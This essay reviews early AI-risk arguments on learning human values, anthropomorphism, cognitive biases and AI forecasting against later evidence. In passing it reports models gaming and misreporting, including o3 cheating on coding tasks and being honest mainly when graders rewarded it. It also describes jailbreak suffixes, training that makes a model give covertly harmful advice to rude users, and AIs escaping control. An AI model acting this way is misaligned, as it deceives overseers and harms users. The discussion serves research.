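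Muehlhauser and Helm had hoped to use this division between habit and planning. They suggested that people make inconsistent choices because a crude habit system interferes with a more sensible planning system. If so, scientists might find a consistent "hidden" set of values in the planning system and give those to a machine. The idea is less promising if the two systems can't be separated cleanly. A more basic problem is that planning works out how to reach an outcome but doesn't itself supply the outcome's value. The third premise broadly holds up, because the brain's valuations are complicated and change with context. Whether scientists could get around this by extracting values from the planning system is still an open question, and developers have not needed to do so.

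### The network that was supposed to find tanks

Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected the idea that a machine might learn people's values from examples if people can't write them down. They illustrated the danger with a story in which the army trained a neural network to tell photographs of a forest with hidden tanks from photographs of the same forest without them. The network did very well, even on photographs it had not seen in training, but failed completely on a new batch. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the ones without on a cloudy day.

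The story is almost certainly untrue. Gwern collected dozens of versions for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and could not trace any of them to an experiment. The versions differ on whether it happened in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, whether the tanks were American or Soviet, and whether the sun shone on the tanks or on the empty forest. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 1992 article in which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus call the story a "legend" and, as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks*, do not try to source it. But the wording Muehlhauser and Helm quote matches a book from the same year in which Hubert Dreyfus tells the story as fact.

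The rumour that a tank-detecting network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones probably began as an objection from an audience member. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in an email, quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, that he had raised this objection at a talk about such a network about half a century earlier. Gwern thinks the talk may have been about a real project by Laveen Kanal and a colleague. Their method included a step that removed differences in overall brightness, so the objection probably did not apply. Kanal later recalled that the project worked well enough for the army to classify the reports, which would have kept the researchers from publishing anything that contradicted the rumour.

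Real networks do learn the wrong pattern. One image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright mark that often appeared on photographs of them, and the game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin made a similar mistake. But Gwern argues that the tank story exaggerates the problem, because most systems lose some accuracy on new photographs without failing completely. In a 2011 test, a program's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57 to 36 per cent when researchers tried it on a different collection of images.

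The worry about wrong patterns was therefore justified, although the story is false. But Muehlhauser and Helm drew a much broader lesson, that goal systems "must be explicit to be safe". This does not follow, and their own genie example is a good argument against it, since the genie's goals are perfectly explicit and the results are terrible. They tried to avoid the contradiction by making explicit only the procedure by which the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected on their own desires, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. They admitted that nobody knew which procedure to use, whose values to start from, or how far different people's values would converge. Nobody has yet written such a procedure in a form that a machine could run.

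In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm quote Good's 1982 suggestion of giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, together with "examples of discussions of ethics". The machine would use these to form one or more consistent theories of ethics, detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations. Muehlhauser and Helm considered this unsafe for a very powerful machine, because it might generalise wrongly and would meet situations unlike any of its examples.

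Good's plan is closer than the other to what developers did. Language models learn from a huge number of examples and arguments about right and wrong, though the models don't produce a consistent theory. His decision to include discussions also looks wise, since Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good behaviour worked much better when the AI in them explained its reasons.

### What language models changed

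Language models can answer moral questions competently even though nobody gave them a formal definition of good. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Two years later they reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist.

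Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that several models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. People are also inconsistent, but they did not show this bias.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should now think AI safety easier than they once did. Their older writings contained many machines that followed instructions too literally. In one essay by Yudkowsky, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out. Nate Soares used the broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron and which floods the room. Barnett separated two problems in these stories:

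1. Obtaining a usable measure of which outcomes people consider good or bad.
2. Getting a powerful machine to act on that measure.

Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a very intelligent machine to *understand* human values. Understanding alone would not solve the first problem, because the machine might lie or stay silent. But when people asked GPT-4 which outcomes were good, it answered about as reliably as an ordinary person, and it generally did what they meant. Barnett concluded that the first problem was close to solved, and argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard. Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

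Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping the machine's own preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values made this harder because designers could make more mistakes when trying to build a more complicated target into those preferences.

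Other commenters tried to find what the two sides disagreed about. One suggested that designers no longer have to specify all of human morality, because they can write a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Another replied that an instruction to call a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. The comparison is not quite fair, because a stranger would be slow and know little about the situation, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. But it shows that good advice is useful only if the machine follows it.

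Yudkowsky distinguishes between predicting human preferences and sharing them, but a commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts them, since nobody can yet say what the difference would look like inside the network. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that GPT-4's decency might be fake but thought it simpler to suppose that its good behaviour generalises naturally, as a person's would. Vojta Kovarik, in the comments, thought that current models did care about human preferences, and that the problem had always been to make powerful models care reliably, including under much greater pressure.

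Later evidence supports Kovarik's position best. OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tasks even though it could tell METR that the user would not want this, as Yudkowsky's distinction would predict. But in *Teaching Claude Why*, a small amount of training on ethical advice almost eliminated one model's misbehaviour in the test dilemmas. That would be hard to explain if the model had not already learned most of what it needed about human values, which supports Barnett's view that having those values in usable form makes the remaining problem easier.

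Barnett was right about the first problem, at least for ordinary cases and at the level of ordinary human judgement. Muehlhauser and Helm's claim that nobody could write human values down has held up, but developers made it irrelevant by letting machines learn those values. Nobody yet knows whether a much more capable machine would act on the values it had learned, and better neuroscience of human values would not answer that question.

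A machine may not need the whole of human morality to be safe. Joseph Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that what matters most is whether an AI rejects opportunities to go rogue, for instance by escaping human control. It could do so without wanting the same future as people, or even having human-like motives. This standard is much less demanding than Muehlhauser and Helm's, but the AI would have to reject every dangerous opportunity it encountered, including kinds its developers had never thought to test.

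## Human intuition as a guide to machine minds

People usually guess how a machine would behave in an untested situation by imagining what a person would do. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that this works on other people only because they have the same kind of brain, and that it can't be trusted with anything else. The same book included his chapter on the errors people make when they judge disasters. If both chapters were right, intuition would mislead people about what AIs will be like and how much danger they pose. A shortened version of the AI chapter later appeared in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, with a reply by the philosopher Colin Allen.

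### One design for everyone

In a draft of the AI chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) borrowed an argument from Tooby and Cosmides. If a trait needs ten independently inherited genes, and half the population carries each one, only (1/2)^10 of people, or 1 in 1,024, have all ten. An incomplete set does nothing, so a new gene that works only alongside the other nine gives almost no advantage until those nine are common. If 99 per cent of people carry each gene, about 90 per cent have the whole trait. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if each part becomes nearly universal before selection can favour the parts that depend on it.

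Simpler features can still vary. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, Yudkowsky wrote, but both have wings. He concluded that people everywhere share one mental design and differ only in details.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the genes are inherited independently, and in a few species they aren't. Male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, come in three types. Some defend a patch of ground, some hang around the defenders, and some look like females and mate by stealth. The types differ by a block of about 125 genes that a bird inherits together, like a single gene. Nobody has found a comparable block that gives some people a different kind of mind. Differences in human intelligence and personality involve thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. The claim that complex adaptations are nearly universal has held up,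 apart from sex differences and rare exceptions.

Yudkowsky's evidence about emotions has held up less well. He cited research showing that people in every known culture express joy, anger, fear and a few other emotions with the same facial expressions. In 2014 Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces by feeling, and their piles did not match the expected categories. A 2019 review led by Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry. People everywhere may still share the same emotions, but their faces are a less reliable sign of them than he thought.

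### The range of possible minds

For most of human history, the only powerful intelligences people met were other people, so it made sense to predict others by imagining oneself in their place. Yudkowsky thought people do this without noticing, even when they know better. He cited an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil in which people said they believed God could be in many places at once, but retold stories about God as if he were in one place and finished one task before starting the next. Another group made the same mistake, though less often, when retelling the same stories about Uncomp, a computer with sensors on every square centimetre of the Earth. Anyone who tells a story has to put events in some order, so part of the effect may come from storytelling rather than from beliefs about minds.

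Yudkowsky's best-known example came from the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. An insect with a different evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. The artist probably treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without asking what the insect wanted. Yudkowsky then imagined the artist defending the picture by saying that an advanced alien would notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer it. This defense repeats the mistake, because an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want different tastes. People still reason this way when they argue that a sufficiently clever AI would see that its goals were pointless and choose better ones.

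Bostrom quoted the insect story when he argued that an AI's goals could be stranger than an alien's. An alien from a social species, he said, might feel loyalty to its group and resent freeloaders. He also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi for ever, than one with values like a person's.

Yudkowsky described a huge space of possible minds in which all of humanity occupies a tiny dot. He wrote that two AIs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will be human-like just because it is intelligent. But it doesn't show which minds engineers will build, because engineers don't choose from that space at random. Similarly, nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but newspapers are readable because people don't write them by choosing letters at random.

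Bostrom's paper listed inheritance as one of three ways to predict an AI's goals, meaning that a machine made from a human template might keep the template's motives. He had brain emulation in mind. Language models also inherit something from humans, but they get it from human writing rather than a human brain.

Researchers who study animal behaviour have had a similar argument. For much of the twentieth century they treated any comparison with human feelings as a beginner's mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", the refusal to see a real likeness. Chimpanzees and people share recent ancestors, so he thought that similar behaviour probably had similar causes. Language models share no ancestors with people, so any case for a likeness has to rest on what the models learned.

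### Characters made from text

Anthropic now recommends almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's advice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to imitate all kinds of characters in human writing, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, developers should reason about the Assistant's psychology much as they would about a person's. As an example of human-like behaviour, the paper mentions that Claude once told staff it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, details that a machine would have no reason to mention if its mind owed nothing to people.

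*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested how easily human characters influence the Assistant. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person advising another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the adviser still sounds friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. They then had another AI play a user in ordinary conversations about subjects such as medicine and home safety. The model gave harmful advice 16 per cent of the time when the user was rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave rude users harmful advice 0.9 per cent of the time.

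This model behaved as if it resented an insult, which a giant insect would not do, even though fewer than 2 per cent of its training stories showed a person resenting one. Intuition about people would have predicted this fairly well. The model also picked up traits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones. It picked them up more readily from characters with ties to elite universities than from those with ties to less prestigious ones, too, which no obvious intuition predicts.

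Bostrom's claim that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like ones now looks doubtful for general-purpose systems. Developers got general ability by training models on human text, which also produced human-like tendencies. They would have to do extra work to build a language model whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi.

### Human errors and inhuman ones

Language models make some human mistakes, but not all those we would expect if they had simply absorbed the human mind. In tests of 45 models, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found behaviour consistent with human biases in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of the situations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared six models with a sample of people on 16 known effects and found that the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them.

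Models are sometimes more sensible than people. Suppose a light turns red 70 per cent of the time and green otherwise, at random. Someone who always guesses red will be right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess red about 70 per cent of the time, which lowers their accuracy to 58 per cent. On a task of this kind, only 30 per cent of people always chose the likelier option, but all six models did. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites another comparison, in which the violation rate for probability judgements was 18.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 58.5 per cent for people.

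Other errors seem unlike any a person would make. In CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, one of the speakers describes playing rock-paper-scissors with chatbots. The chatbot goes first, loses every round, and when asked why, suggests that its opponent must be good at reading robot minds. That was in early 2025 or before, and newer models probably do better. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that adding a string of near-nonsense to a harmful request, which would not persuade a person, could make a model comply, and that the same string often worked on models from other companies.

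One model can pass a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers that did not mention animals. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. People have no equivalent way of passing on a taste, so anyone relying on human intuition would have thought the numbers harmless.

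### What similar insides would mean

Systems that behave similarly might also work similarly inside. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, because they are all modelling the same world. If this extended to brains, Yudkowsky's map would be misleading, since capable minds would all fall within a small part of it.

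The evidence for the hypothesis has weakened. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measures of similarity rise as networks get larger, whether or not the networks have anything in common. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent overall convergence, but agreement about close neighbours survived, even between image and text networks. For example, two networks may both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "lorry" but differ in the distance between "cat" and "dog". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly concluded that networks converge on structure rather than exact geometry.

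Comparisons with brains have had a similar history. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the internal activity of GPT-2 could predict nearly all the predictable variation in some recordings of people's brains as they read sentences. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of this success came from how researchers had divided the data. Brain activity changes slowly, so with the data divided that way, a crude method that used only how close in time two recordings were could do better than the language model. Networks probably do resemble brains to some extent, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

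Even a close match would be weak evidence about motives, since a bank manager and a bank robber may have very similar mental pictures of a bank but want different things from it.

### Choosing goals without instructions

Most comparisons of people and models set the goal in advance, so they can't show what a model would choose to pursue. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let models choose. In their game, a player picks one of six potions to brew and then guesses the ingredients and their order. The recipe for each potion never changes, and some recipes contain clues to others. The player gets no reward for learning more than one recipe. The game ends with a surprise test on all the potions.

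The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. People tended to work through the potions, learn them gradually and then practise them in rotation. They got 40 per cent of their attempts right during the game and 64 per cent on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test than expected from their game scores, because they had found a recipe that worked and kept using it. Unlike people, most models also favoured the first potion on the list.

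Every model's runs were further from the nearest person than people were from one another. That includes Centaur, which its developers trained on psychology experiment results to imitate people. Telling the models to act like the students in the original study made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest and matched people on several measures, though its runs were less varied. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5.4 gave similar results when it played on the same website as the people.

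This is the best evidence here against assuming that a model wants what a person wants because it talks like one. But it is evidence about behaviour, and a model may brew the same potion again either because it has no curiosity or because it took the aim of the game to be succeeding as often as possible.

*Story Imprinting* reports contrary evidence. In the stories used for one experiment, a character's posture suggests that she dislikes working on spreadsheets, but she never says so and gives good advice about them. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. It had apparently learned the implied dislike as well as the helpful words.

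However, the character may not fully explain the model's behavior. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had models play characters from books and scripts, then removed the character and compared the choices. In about three cases out of four, the character would have accepted the model's own default. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious. An AI's apparently mild temperament may therefore come from the model, the character or both. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether anything outside the Assistant character has aims of its own. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the further objection that models' behavior is too inconsistent to explain by a coherent set of beliefs and desires.

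Yudkowsky's ban on anthropomorphism is refuted as a rule for predicting language models, because knowledge of people does predict some of what the models do. It is an open question whether the models' motives resemble human ones. OpenAI's o3 kept its promises far more often when it believed that graders rewarded honesty, which would have looked just like good character to someone who saw only its behavior.

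His chapter was more accurate about developers. He compared early enthusiasts for neural networks and backpropagation to alchemists who expected gold without knowing why their recipe should produce it. Neural networks trained with backpropagation eventually worked, which he did not expect. But he also described researchers who would build an AI by accumulating methods that worked, without deeply understanding the result, and would then believe it was friendly for equally vague reasons. This is a fair description of how deep learning developed, but the belief in friendliness fits some developers better than others, since several leading companies say openly that they don't know how to make a much more capable AI safe.

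### Three biases

The companion chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), was about how people judge danger. It drew on work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others, who found that people judge by quick rules of thumb that lead to predictable errors. Yudkowsky told readers that the results were robust, and in the AI chapter he called cognitive biases "settled science". Psychologists have since had to abandon many famous findings, so the three results that matter most for catastrophic risk are worth checking.

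**Availability.** People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked whether R is more often the first or third letter of an English word. Most people chose the first, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park", but R is more often the third. A 1978 study found that people thought accidents killed as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, such errors correlated closely with how much newspapers wrote about each cause of death.

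The letter experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Tversky and Kahneman used five consonants that all appear more often as the third letter of a word than as the first, while most consonants are more common as the first letter. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in German in 1998, people's guesses roughly followed the true frequencies and did not fit the availability explanation. The errors about causes of death are better supported, though part of the pattern would appear in any set of rough guesses, because people who are unsure tend to avoid very high and very low numbers.

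In a study of scope neglect, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil and choose an amount based on how sad that makes them.

The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the survey also gave the deaths as a share of all the birds, which ranged only from "much less than 1 per cent" to about 2 per cent, so all three problems may have sounded small. Later surveys have often found that people will pay more for a larger benefit, but far less than proportionally more. In a study that Yudkowsky also cites, people told of a drinking-water risk 600 times as large would pay only four times as much to remove it. Complete indifference to scale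 is therefore uncommon, but there is good evidence that people respond only weakly to it.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky thought that people's judgement of extinction involved something worse than ordinary scope neglect, because the subject seems to "trigger a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

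**The conjunction fallacy.** Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked 88 students to rank statements about her by probability, and 89 per cent ranked her being a feminist bank teller as more likely than her being a bank teller. It cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

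Some psychologists suspected that people took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman let 125 students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They would win $25 if their chosen sequence came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, but 65 per cent bet on the longer one, presumably because it had more green.

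Of the three, this result has replicated best, though it depends on the wording. When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many out of 100 women like Linda would be bank tellers, and how many would be feminist bank tellers, the share of people making the error fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten. So people can often avoid the mistake if someone helps them picture a group.

### Which way the errors point

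Yudkowsky used these findings mainly to explain why people ignore the risk of extinction. Nobody remembers an extinction, and the number of deaths is too large to grasp emotionally. But each bias can also exaggerate a fear. He recognized this, and complained that journalists cite *The Terminator* as though it had already happened.

A fourth bias, the affect heuristic, is the tendency to let an overall good or bad feeling about something shape every judgement of it. In one experiment, people who read about the benefits of nuclear power came to see it as less risky, though they had learned nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once felt no anxiety about AI because he expected so much good from it.

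| Bias | How it could hide a danger from AI | How it could exaggerate one |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | No one can recall an extinction | Everyone can recall films about killer robots |
| Scope neglect | Eight billion deaths feel little worse than a million | One alarming incident may cause as much fear as a far larger threat |
| Conjunction fallacy | A detailed plan for controlling AI sounds likely to work | A detailed story of an AI takeover sounds likely to happen |
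| Affect heuristic | People who enjoy using AI see less risk in it | People who dislike AI companies see more |

The conjunction fallacy is the most awkward bias for writers on AI risk. People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Seven independent events that each have a 90 per cent chance will all happen only 48 per cent of the time, while at least one of seven independent disasters that each have a 10 per cent chance will happen 52 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky stressed the second case, because humanity could die out in many different ways. The argument about AI is more like the first, because it requires machines to exceed human ability, to pursue goals people don't share, and to resist correction. Someone who gives each of those three steps an 80 per cent chance should give the whole argument 51 per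 cent, though a vivid telling may make it feel nearer to 80. But each step can come true in several ways, and a critic can make almost any argument look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

Scope neglect concerns how much people care about an outcome, so correcting for it doesn't help them judge how likely the outcome is. Someone who has learned to multiply by the number of lives at stake can still go badly wrong if they multiply eight billion lives by a made-up probability.

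Yudkowsky warned that readers apply this research to their opponents and forget to apply it to themselves, so he avoided mentioning such results without a caution. One result is that experts who give ranges they are 98 per cent sure contain the right answer may still be wrong far more than 2 per cent of the time. In one experiment, people missed 42.6 per cent of the time. "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" he asked. By that test, it is still unsettled whether bias makes people underestimate the danger from AI. The biases are mostly real, but no one has measured their combined effect on this question, and doing so would require knowing the true size of the risk.

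### The forecasting record

Unlike predictions of AI danger, predictions of AI progress can be checked to see who was wrong and in which direction. Psychologists would have had some reason to expect these predictions to be too optimistic. Yudkowsky described students who took 55 days to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. AI forecasts in the 1960s had also underestimated how long the work would take.

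Recently, people have mostly underestimated AI progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

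| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |
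| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

Todd explains his own forecasting errors without much reference to psychology. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time, but the faster trend continued. He also failed to see that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can be as big a step as a later rise from 10 to 20.

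Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. It was still one of the more accurate forecasts. All these results come from the same short period, and one unexpectedly fast trend explains most of them, so they are closer to a single test of the forecasters than to five.

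People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its danger. More capable machines could do more damage, but harm also depends on what the machines pursue, who uses them and how well the safeguards work. A forecaster could be wrong about AI's mathematical ability and right about all of those. The last row of the table is a reason not to judge AI's effects from its abilities alone, because its abilities grew much faster than expected while its effects on the wider economy did not.

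The absence of a catastrophe cannot settle the matter either. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years at 10 per cent, spread evenly, and another puts it at almost nothing. The first should see about a 99.2 per cent chance of getting through any 18 months without one, and the second a chance of nearly 100 per cent. Eighteen months without a catastrophe therefore barely favours one view over the other.

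A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute allows a more direct comparison. It asked superforecasters and AI experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent and the median expert 3 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent, but AI did reach that standard by then. However, the institute found no clear link between individual forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.
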